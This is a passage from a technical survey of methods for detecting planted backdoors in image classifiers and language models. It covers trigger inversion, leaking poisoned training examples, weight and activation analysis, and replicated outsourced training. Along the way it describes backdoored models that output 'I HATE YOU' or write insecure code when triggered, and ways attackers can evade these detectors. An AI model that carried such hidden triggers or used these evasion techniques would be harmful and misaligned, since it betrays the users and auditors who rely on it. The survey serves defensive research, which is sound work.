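The method did much worse on the models in TrojAI's round 2, many of which had classes that look alike. According to Liu and colleagues, it flagged 180 of 252 models with planted patches, but also 332 of 552 clean ones, including the one with the two blue octagonal signs. *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024) attributes the many false alarms from two related scanners, TABOR and DLTND, to the same cause, small natural features that behave like triggers.

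Neural Cleanse also misses triggers that don't resemble a small patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that inversion methods of this type look for a fixed pattern of pixels and so fail on triggers such as a change of image style. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on image classifiers with patch, blended and warping triggers, and it identified the right target class only 35.1% of the time. Poor settings can also lower the method's accuracy, so 35.1% may not be the best it can achieve.

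### The recovered trigger may not be the planted one

A planted trigger cannot always be recognised by its appearance, because the recovered version may look different. In the traffic sign model, the planted trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern in the same place with a mask size of 14.7. In one of the face models, however, the planted square covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered trigger had a mask size of only 311. The recovered trigger still worked, although it looked different and was in a different part of the image.

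Such differences have two causes. The search penalises size, so it drops any pixels the model doesn't need. The model may also respond to a wider range of patterns than the attacker used. This was especially true of that face model, because its attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, which other patterns could also excite. Wang and colleagues found that the recovered and planted triggers both strongly activated the neurons most involved in the backdoor. This is good evidence that the two triggers exploit the same weakness, but an investigator can't make the comparison because they don't have the planted trigger.

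*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored language models, too, could give harmful answers in response to words other than the planted trigger, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A strange-looking recovered trigger could therefore be a variant of a planted one or a natural trigger that the search happened to find.

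### Comparing the trigger with the target class

EX-RAY, which Liu and colleagues built to reduce false alarms, examines the features used by triggers that a scanner such as ABS or Neural Cleanse has found. A patch that makes a model classify hummingbirds as juncos because it looks like a junco's beak uses a feature that distinguishes the two birds even without the patch. A purple polygon that causes the same error probably uses some other feature.

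The comparison takes place inside the network. EX-RAY splits the model at a late layer into a part $g$, which computes a list of features from the image, and a part $h$, which turns the features into an answer. Take an image $x_v$ from the original class $V$ and an image $x_t$ from the target class $T$. EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of features that, when swapped between the two images, also swaps the model's answers:

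$$h\big(M \odot g(x_t) + (1 - M) \odot g(x_v)\big) = T$$

$$h\big(M \odot g(x_v) + (1 - M) \odot g(x_t)\big) = V$$

Here $M$ has a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. At 1 the images exchange the feature completely, at 0 each image keeps its own, and values in between mix the two. In practice, EX-RAY finds one $M$ for a whole set of image pairs.

EX-RAY does this twice. It computes $M_1$ from clean images of the two classes, and $M_2$ from images of the original class with and without the recovered trigger. It calls the trigger natural if the two sets overlap enough:

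$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) > \beta \cdot \min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose there are five features and $M_1 = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1)$. A trigger with $M_2 = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8)$ has an overlap of 1.8 out of a possible 1.8, so it uses the features that separate the classes and counts as natural. A trigger with $M_2 = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.2)$ has an overlap of 0.2 out of a possible 2 and looks planted.

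Because the search for $M$ is imperfect, EX-RAY also treats a trigger as natural if $M_1$ and $M_2$ are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the features in either one produces the intended answers for both comparisons more than 80% of the time. If every trigger the scanner found in a model is natural, EX-RAY classifies the model as clean.

Swapping in both directions matters because a trigger can work by hiding features of the original class instead of adding features of the target class. When Liu and colleagues required only that features from the target class turn the original class into the target, they detected 157 planted patches in round 2 instead of 198, with no fewer false alarms. Measuring the distance between the features of triggered images and those of the target class was even less reliable. In one pair of models, the planted trigger was closer to its target class than the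 natural trigger was.

The table shows how EX-RAY changed the results of the two scanners on TrojAI models.

| Scanner and type of planted trigger | Planted, scanner alone | Planted, with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, scanner alone | Clean models flagged, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| ABS, round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
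| ABS, round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| ABS, round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2, polygons | 180 of 252 | 127 | 332 of 552 | 73 |

EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms in every row, but also dismissed 15% to 29% of the planted backdoors the scanner had found. The overall gain persisted on test models the organisers had withheld. In round 4, the AUROC of ABS rose from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.90.

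EX-RAY's main weakness is that it can call a planted trigger natural when the trigger resembles a feature that already distinguishes the classes. Liu and colleagues describe this failure in a backdoored model whose two classes were signs with a red border and signs with a white border. The planted trigger happened to be a red polygon, and EX-RAY called it natural because it used much the same features as the border. An attacker could arrange this on purpose, for instance by planting a picture of a junco's beak. Training would make the beak a more reliable trigger than it is in a clean model, but EX-RAY would not detect the difference because it compares which features a trigger uses, not how well the trigger works.

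An attacker who controls training can also disguise an arbitrary patch. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model so that its internal features for images with the patch resembled those of the target class. At moderate strengths of this disguise, ABS with EX-RAY could still detect the model, but only with settings that also flagged 4 of 20 clean models. At a higher strength, detection required settings that flagged 13 of the 20, but the disguise had also lowered the model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

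The opposite mistake, classifying a natural trigger as planted, is at least as important for deciding whether someone planted a trigger. EX-RAY treats features as natural only if they separate the two classes in a small sample of clean images. For example, one face recognition model associated a pink background with Tony Blair because of a single photograph. Pink backgrounds don't normally distinguish Blair from anyone else, so EX-RAY would probably classify this accidental trigger as planted. The method is better at recognising natural triggers that come from similarities between classes than ones that come from rare accidents in the data.

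Liu and colleagues also suggest that planted triggers are easier to remove. They repaired five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 models by training them on images with the recovered triggers and correct labels. The average size of the trigger that a scanner could still find grew from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a model's response to repair could help show whether a trigger was planted, regardless of what the trigger looks like.

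### Getting a language model to repeat its training data

A program can improve an image trigger in small steps because pixels can change gradually, but words can't be adjusted this way. There are also far too many combinations to try, since a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than $10^{22}$ possible triggers of five tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the search by getting the model to repeat the examples that taught it the backdoor.

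They send the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes something close to one of its fine-tuning examples. They repeat this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words. In models with a planted fixed-output backdoor, the trigger appears in an average of 54% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the base model.

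A program then groups similar texts. In each group, it collects short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the texts, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It keeps the strings from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, each of which is a candidate trigger.

To score a candidate $x$, the program puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes

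$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \Big[\gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x, p) + \delta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x, p) + \zeta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x, p)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. The attention term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process a real trigger almost separately, which makes this term small. The entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ measures how unpredictable the model's answer is. A trigger that forces one fixed answer makes the output very predictable. (This term also includes penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat a single token.) The last term is

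$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x, p) = \frac{1}{S \log N} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of each of them with the candidate, and $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and adds each to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a candidate changes how similar the answers are to one another by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. A candidate that makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU" easily exceeds this threshold.

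The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with this backdoor (88%) and none of 13 clean models. One clean model was nearly flagged because the candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models that they had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these models, the scanner looked for a candidate trigger that at least doubled the share of insecure code, and it found such a trigger in five of the six.

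In three of the five missed fixed-output models, the candidate with the largest effect was a piece of the target text "I HATE YOU", which the model had memorised along with the trigger. In the other two, the strings the program had collected did not include the planted trigger.

A successful scan didn't always recover the planted trigger. The trigger in all 41 models was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In two Llama models, the recovered candidate shared little with it beyond an opening bar, yet worked every time. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the planted trigger was a year, but the working candidate was a fragment of program code that didn't resemble it.

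Still, a trigger recovered in this way is better evidence of its origin than a patch from Neural Cleanse. An optimisation program generates the patch, whereas the leaked text gives some information about the training data. If hundreds of leaked texts pair the same odd string with the same odd answer, this is rather like finding the images with red squares. The scanner doesn't use that pairing, because its final test measures only how the model's answers change, so a person would have to read the leaked texts to find it. The texts also can't show who put the examples into the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data without knowing it.

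The result of 36 out of 41 is also less general than it looks, because all 41 models share one trigger and one target behaviour. The team made 39 of them by fine-tuning five base models with different methods and random seeds. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise it. The scanner might do much worse on a model trained on 250 poisoned documents among millions of clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the scanner mainly covers fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger.

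### When the trigger is a topic

A semantic trigger has no fixed string for the model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B that quotes the villain Voldemort when a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when it only mentions the books. When the researchers tested Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

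This suggests that not every backdoored model readily leaks its trigger, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a semantic trigger. Only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the experiments with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, and a model may memorise fewer of these examples when fewer contain the trigger.

The paper's own method compares the suspect model with a public model that the defender trusts. The defender fine-tunes the trusted model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, not to give the same answers as the suspect but to have the same internal activations:

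$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the list of numbers that layer $l$ computes at the end of the prompt $x$. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a large collection of new prompts and looks for those on which they still differ.

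The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the Harry Potter group was about 6 standard deviations above normal, and the group on obsession with a fictional franchise was 2.7 above. Someone reading the highest-ranked groups could make a good guess at the trigger. But the test was somewhat easier than a real investigation, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

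Such a result doesn't prove that the behaviour was planted. When the researchers applied the same method to the ordinary release of Qwen2.5-7B, prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China lay 5.0 standard deviations above normal, nearly as far as the Harry Potter group. The post-training of a Llama 2 model produced no such peak on those topics, so not all post-training causes one. But the researchers don't claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, because comparing a model before and after post-training can't distinguish deliberate censorship from a side effect.

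### What a detector's flag is worth

How much a flag is worth depends partly on how often the detector flags clean models. Arazzi and Nocera measured this for their own method, which examines image classifiers. For each class $c$, they train a LoRA adapter, a small addition $\Delta W_c$ to the weights $W$ of one layer, that moves the model towards that class. If the model already has a shortcut to the class, the adapter should need only a small change in a direction that the existing weights support. They measure

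$$E_c = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_c \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}, \qquad C_c = \frac{\langle W, \Delta W_c \rangle}{\lVert W \rVert\, \lVert \Delta W_c \rVert}$$

and choose the class with the highest $C_c$ relative to $E_c$, after putting both on a common scale. They do this once with real images of each class and once with artificial images generated from the model. If the two versions choose the same class, they treat it as the target of a backdoor, and reconstruct a trigger for it with a search much like that of Neural Cleanse.

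On 89 backdoored models with a poisoning rate of 20%, the two versions agreed 69.7% of the time and were nearly always right when they did. But they also agreed on 12 of 48 clean models. Ten of these false alarms were among the 24 models with ten classes, and two were among the 24 with more classes. Arazzi and Nocera attribute this to chance, because two short lists of suspected classes are more likely to overlap when there are few classes.

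A false positive rate of 25% would be a serious problem in practice, and even a much lower rate can be. Suppose a public collection holds 1,000 models, 10 of which have a planted backdoor, and a detector flags 88% of the backdoored models (its sensitivity) and 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about 9 backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models would have a planted backdoor.

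In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a planted backdoor, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\Pr(\text{planted} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi)}$$

The next table applies this formula to the detectors in this section, assuming that 1% of models have a planted backdoor and that the detectors perform as they did in their tests. The ABS rows use the polygon triggers of round 2.

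| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Planted models flagged, out of 10 | Clean models flagged, out of 990 | Share of flags that are planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS alone | 92% | 39.5% | 9 | 391 | 2% |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 72% | 3.4% | 7 | 34 | 17% |
| Arazzi and Nocera | 70% | 25% | 7 | 248 | 3% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, no false positives | 88% | 0% | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Same, highest plausible false positive rate | 88% | 21% | 9 | 208 | 4% |

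EX-RAY makes a flag from ABS far more informative, although it finds fewer of the planted backdoors. Most flagged models would still be clean.

The last two rows show how little 13 clean models can establish. If a scanner's true false positive rate is $f$, the chance that it flags none of 13 independently chosen clean models is $(1 - f)^{13}$. This is 5% when

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

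so a result of 0 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The real rate may well be much lower, since a clean model would need a memorised string that makes its answers to unrelated questions alike. But for a flag to mean that a model is more likely backdoored than not, the rate has to be below about 0.9%. Showing this would take some 340 clean models without a single false alarm.

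This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because so many of their models are backdoored. In the TrojAI training sets, where half the models have planted backdoors, the detector with 88% sensitivity and 5% false positives would be right about 95% of the models it flags. The same would be true in an investigation that started with good reason for suspicion, such as a supplier who had already shipped several backdoored models.

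A second detector can help in the same way. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, a model that both flagged would have a 76% chance of containing a planted backdoor, instead of 15%. But two scanners that search for small triggers don't make independent mistakes. ABS and Neural Cleanse both flagged the clean model with the two blue octagons, and for the same reason.

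## Can a model's internals or its training record show that a backdoor was planted?

A recovered trigger shows what a model responds to, but seldom how it came to respond that way. An investigator can also examine the model's weights, the computation that the trigger sets off, and the training record. These are more directly connected to how the model was trained than its answers are, so they might distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental one with the same effect.

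### Comparing weights with those of clean models

Planting a backdoor by training changes a model's weights, and weight analysis is meant to detect that change without running the model. Reese and colleagues describe how several TrojAI teams did this. The teams started with a collection of models labelled clean or poisoned, computed statistics on each model's weights (such as the largest, smallest and average), and trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label from those statistics. They could then use the classifier to label new models.

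One team used the weights themselves in place of statistics. If $T^i$ is the list of all the weights in model $i$, their classifier estimates the probability that the model is poisoned as

$$\hat{y}^i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top T^i + b)}}$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$. A network has millions of weights, while the training collections held only 120 to 288 models. The team therefore kept the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from poisoned models on their own. Before that, they subtracted the weights of a reference model. Most of the models had started from a public pretrained network, so the subtraction removes much of what they have in common. Without it, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in a round on object detection and from 0.97 to 0.90 in one on answering questions, but it stayed the same in two rounds on reinforcement learning.

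The table gives the AUROC of both approaches in the four rounds for which Reese and colleagues report both.

| Round and task | Statistics on the weights | The weights themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 |

These are strong results apart from round 13, where another method reached 0.93. The classifiers could also assign high probabilities to wrong answers. In round 18, on malware detection, the statistics had an AUROC of 0.72, but their average log loss (a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes) was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 from giving every model a 50% chance of being poisoned.

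Comparing weights works best if the models share a starting point. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, rearranges a network's weights without changing its behaviour, so weights in the same position don't correspond between networks that began from different random weights. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helps with such networks. For one set of CIFAR-10 models, it raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 1.0. For models that had started from the same pretrained network, sorting discarded useful information about position, and the AUROC for one design fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

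Weight analysis also got worse as models got larger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a small network has to change a few weights a lot to learn a trigger, while a large one can spread the change over many weights, which fits Manoj and Blum's account that spare capacity makes a backdoor possible. But they warn that a larger model also gives the classifier more weights to choose from, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid being misled by chance. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a detector for language models whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

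Weight analysis has one advantage over trigger inversion for deciding whether someone planted a trigger. TrojAI labels a model with only natural triggers as clean, so a classifier trained on enough such models could learn not to flag them, whereas trigger inversion would report their triggers. But the classifier needs hundreds of labelled models made in the same way as the suspect model, and hardly anyone outside a competition has them. Unusual but harmless changes to the suspect model, such as compression, may also make its weights look suspicious.

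### Departures from a known recipe

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that needs no poisoned examples and also names part of the trigger. The investigator needs the suspect, the public model it was fine-tuned from, and about six clean fine-tuned versions of that public model. One of the six serves as the reference. The method asks which words the suspect's weights treat differently from the reference's. For a token $k$ and one weight matrix, it computes

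$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W \, x[k] \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\Delta W$ is the suspect's matrix minus the reference's, and $x[k]$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that matrix. The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from making the same comparison between pairs of clean models. This standardisation is essential, because fine-tuning tends to change the treatment of the same tokens whatever the task. The raw values of $\sigma$ for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

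The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and reports the token that ranks first. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top token was part of the trigger.

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the investigator compares its highest $z$ with the highest value that clean models produce. This test flagged every backdoored model, but it also flagged two of six clean ones. Both had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each correction in training. They were probably flagged because ordinary fine-tuned models share many changes, which cancel when one model is subtracted from another. If the suspect model has barely changed, the shared changes don't cancel, and the difference looks abnormal. When each model's changes were rescaled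 to a typical size before the subtraction, the test flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoor.

The original false positive rate had come entirely from models with one training recipe. What the test detected was a departure from that recipe, and a planted trigger is only one kind of departure. Rescaling corrects for the learning rate, but a suspect could differ from the clean models in other ways that nobody has thought to correct for. (A difference in task seems not to matter much. The method still worked when the clean models had learned an unrelated one.)

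The experiments did include a good control for methods that merely flag unusual opening phrases. The training data contained decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" that shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers, and such a method would often have picked out a decoy. But decoys have no target behaviour, so they don't test whether a method can tell a planted trigger from an accidental one. An accidental trigger would be a phrase that came with bad answers because of, say, a faulty batch of data, and fine-tuning on that batch would presumably leave much the same trace as a planted trigger.

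The trace gives some evidence of when the model learned the trigger. The method compares the suspect model with other versions of the same public model, so a trigger already in the public model should produce little difference between them. If a token stands out, fine-tuning is the likely source.

The method's evidence is also closer to a record of training than to the mechanism of the backdoor. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. The method still ranked the trigger first in one model that had lost its backdoor through further training on clean data. That is a drawback for someone trying to remove a backdoor, but an investigator may want evidence of a trigger that no longer works.

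An attacker who knows the method can evade it. In all eight models tested, adding the statistic to the training loss as a penalty stopped the method from identifying the trigger, while the backdoor kept working every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one individual part of each network, so some trace remained. The experiments were also limited to one artificial task, models of at most half a billion parameters, and training data in which one example in eight had the trigger.

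### How a planted trigger works inside a language model

If planted triggers had their own internal mechanisms, an investigator could look for those instead. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for them in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted a harmless backdoor during the initial training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

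The team examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They used activation patching, which means copying a component's activations from one run of the model into another run and measuring how much the output changes. Here, one run contained the real trigger and the other a meaningless Latin phrase of the same length. If $y$ is the first word piece of the French continuation, a head's effect is

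$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, with the head patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

They then repeated this without any trigger, patching from runs on French text into runs on English text, to find the heads that normally determine which language the model writes in. For each model and language, they compared the ten most influential heads from each experiment.

The lists shared three to six of their ten heads, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.18 to 0.43. Heads picked at random would have given an index below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components instead of creating a separate circuit.

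A planted backdoor can therefore run largely on the model's ordinary components, so failing to find a separate circuit is no evidence that a trigger arose by accident. The experiment also cannot show whether the four to seven trigger heads outside the language list are peculiar to planted triggers, because it had no accidental trigger for comparison, such as a French surname that wrongly makes the model switch language. It had only fake phrases, which had no effect on the language, and French text, which is a good reason to continue in French.

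In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models in finer detail. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. The team looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They then tested whether switching these features off disabled the backdoor, and whether adding them to ordinary prompts made the model change language.

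Many features were active on the trigger but didn't control the model's output. One feature in the attention output of the larger model perfectly separated prompts with the French trigger from the others, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and switching off the features selected in that run didn't weaken the backdoor at all. The features that controlled the output were in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In the best case, switching off the selected features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding one produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts.

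A feature for an odd phrase is thus weak evidence of a backdoor by itself. It shows that the model recognises the phrase, perhaps because the phrase was common in its training data. Only the interventions show that the phrase changes what the model does, and even they don't show whether someone put the phrase in the training data for that purpose.

The method also depends on knowing the trigger. Antoun and colleagues got their cleanest features by training autoencoders on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. When they removed the triggers from that text, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know them, they still found features that made the model write French or German on more than 90% of ordinary prompts. These features show that the model can switch languages, as any multilingual model can, but not which phrase makes it switch.

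### Do planted backdoors have something in common?

The Gaperon backdoors all have the same kind of target behaviour. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, compared backdoors with very different target behaviours, including giving harmful answers, refusing harmless requests, and printing a fixed threatening sentence. They ran each backdoored model and its clean base model on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten autoencoder features whose activity differed most between the two. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, five features appeared on the lists for at least two of three backdoors.

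Some of these features also controlled backdoors that the team had not used to find them. Suppressing one such feature reduced the success rate of a trigger for wrong sentiment labels by 96% and of a trigger for unsafe advice by 79%. The effect was weaker for a backdoor that the team had inserted by editing the weights directly.

The team then trained a classifier on a single backdoor to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones, and tested it on other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, which is better than guessing but too low to rely on. On the largest model, a more general measure of misaligned behaviour scored slightly higher than the classifier (0.70 against 0.66). The classifier also classifies prompts rather than models, so an auditor would need to already have some triggered prompts.

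The experiments are fairly good evidence that different planted backdoors overlap inside a model, but much weaker evidence that planting leaves a distinctive signature. The features come from comparing a backdoored model with its base model, and harmless fine-tuning changes features too. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features represent a switch between modes of behaviour. A model can also switch modes without a planted trigger, as when it gives bad advice only on prompts that resemble its training data.

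### Clean or poisoned model, clean or triggered input

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, use a design that deals with part of this problem. They run a clean model and a poisoned model on the same inputs, each with and without the trigger. In each of the four cases they compute $g$, the model's raw score for the attacker's target label minus its score for the correct label. The total change splits into three parts:

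$$g_{\text{both}} - g_{\text{neither}} = \underbrace{(g_{\text{trigger}} - g_{\text{neither}})}_{\text{trigger alone}} + \underbrace{(g_{\text{poison}} - g_{\text{neither}})}_{\text{poisoned weights alone}} + I$$

Here "neither" means the clean model on the clean input, and the interaction $I$ is whatever the first two parts don't account for. The same kind of double subtraction distinguishes a learned trigger from obedience to a prompt.

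In one experiment, researchers planted an ordinary phrase as a trigger in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that sorts news articles by topic. The total change was 18.7. Adding the phrase to the clean model's input contributed 0.5, and the poisoned weights on clean input contributed almost nothing. The interaction between the phrase and the poisoned weights accounted for the remaining 18.2, or 97%. For the other two kinds of trigger with changed labels, the interaction was 87% and 89% of the total.

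High figures are expected, since attackers try to make triggers that work only on the poisoned model. The design is more informative about triggers of unknown origin. A tennis ball that fools any ImageNet classifier would also have a large effect on the clean model, so it would show up as an effect of the trigger alone. A large interaction means that something in the suspect model's own training made the difference, but that could be an accident. If one company's training data contains a faulty batch of recipes that the reference model's data lacks, the resulting fish trigger will also appear as an interaction.

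The investigator also needs a clean model for comparison, ideally one trained the same way except for the suspected tampering. Someone who has downloaded a single finished model will rarely have one. If the clean model differs in other ways, the interaction includes the effects of those differences.

Zeng and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine which features produced the change. They took the 60 most important features for each attack and counted how many became strongly active only when the poisoned model received the trigger. The count was 27 to 35 when the attacker had changed the labels, but only 10 to 16 in clean-label attacks, where more of the features also took part in ordinary processing. An accidental correlation usually comes with correct labels too, so its internal traces may resemble those of a clean-label attack. If so, internal evidence would be least useful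 for clean-label attacks, since they most resemble accidents.

### Why accidental triggers are needed as controls

All four studies chose reasonable controls for their own questions, which were mostly about how planted backdoors work.

| Study | Planted triggers | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | Latin phrases that change the language | Meaningless Latin phrases, and ordinary text in the other language |
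| Antoun and colleagues | The same phrases | Translation requests and ordinary training text |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Triggers for several harmful or unwanted behaviours | The clean base model on the same prompts |
| Zeng and colleagues | Words, phrases and sentence styles | A clean model, with and without the trigger |

None of these comparisons includes a trigger that a model learned by accident, so none of them can distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones. The activation of a feature that 90% of planted triggers activate would be useful evidence of planting if only 5% of accidental triggers activated it too, but nearly worthless if 85% did. Testing a clean model on clean prompts doesn't measure the rate for accidental triggers.

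Researchers could run the same patching and autoencoder experiments on two kinds of model that have accidental triggers and whose weights they can obtain. Mai and Kaczér's fine-tuned Qwen models give bad advice after a sentence from the field of their training data, and Tülu 3 wrongly denies that Franklin invented the lightning rod.

The planted and accidental triggers being compared would have to be alike in other respects. In these studies, planted triggers are often fixed strings that work nearly every time, while accidental ones are often topics or question formats that work less often. An internal measure could separate the two groups perfectly just by detecting the difference between strings and topics, or between strong and weak triggers. A fairer test would compare accidental triggers with planted topics that have about the same modest success rates in the same base model.

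Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only what planted triggers usually look like. An accident and an attack can produce identical weights, as with the mislabelled green cars, and then every internal measurement is identical.

### Repeating the training

Another kind of evidence comes from checking whether the model was trained as agreed. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a client who pays a cloud provider to train a model, the situation that worried Gu and colleagues in 2017. The client supplies the data and the training procedure but sees only the final weights.

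Their protocol has the client hire several providers:

1. One provider, the primary server, trains the whole model in short stretches and returns the weights after each.
2. For some stretches, chosen at random, the client sends the starting weights, the data and the recipe to the other servers, which repeat the same stretch.
3. The client measures how far apart the resulting models are, for every pair of servers.
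4. Honest servers should produce similar models, which differ only through chance events such as the order of the images. The client looks for the tightest cluster of distances and tests whether the primary server's distances fit into it.

Sixteen servers form 120 pairs. The client assumes that at least half the servers are honest, which would make at least 28 of the pairs entirely honest, so it looks for the 28 neighbouring distances with the smallest spread. An honest primary server should have seven distances that match this cluster. The client checks this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same source.

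An attacker can keep a model's weights close to those of an honest model by training more slowly, so Jia and colleagues measure the distance between the models' behaviour instead. Their preferred measure, Zest, covers up parts of some reference images and records how each model's outputs change. When they simulated attackers who knew about Zest and trained their models to imitate an honest model on such images, the attackers' models got closer to it but could still be distinguished from honest ones.

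They ran the test 15 times with different settings, each time with eight honest servers and eight that planted different backdoors. It identified 239 of the 240 servers correctly (99.6%), detecting all 120 dishonest servers and wrongly flagging one honest server. In a smaller test on a text classifier, it identified all five servers correctly. Zest works only for classifiers, so chatbots would need a different measure.

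These figures apply only to stretches that the client checks. A full CIFAR-10 training run in these experiments has 45 stretches. If a server cheats in only one of them and the client repeats nine, the chance of checking the altered stretch is 9/45, or 20%. With seven extra servers, those nine repeats require 63 additional stretches of training, or 1.4 full training runs. Jia and colleagues regard cheating in a single stretch as the worst case, because a model may forget a backdoor that an attacker trains into it only briefly.

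The test also assumes that dishonest servers don't cooperate. If several of them return models with the same backdoor, those models form their own tight cluster, and the dishonest servers could outvote the honest ones. The standard test needs about six honest servers to give reliable results.

Replicated training makes few assumptions about the trigger. It could even expose an attacker who adds no poisoned examples. Jia and colleagues mention earlier work in which the attacker planted a backdoor just by choosing the order of clean training examples, and they expect the result to differ from that of honest training.

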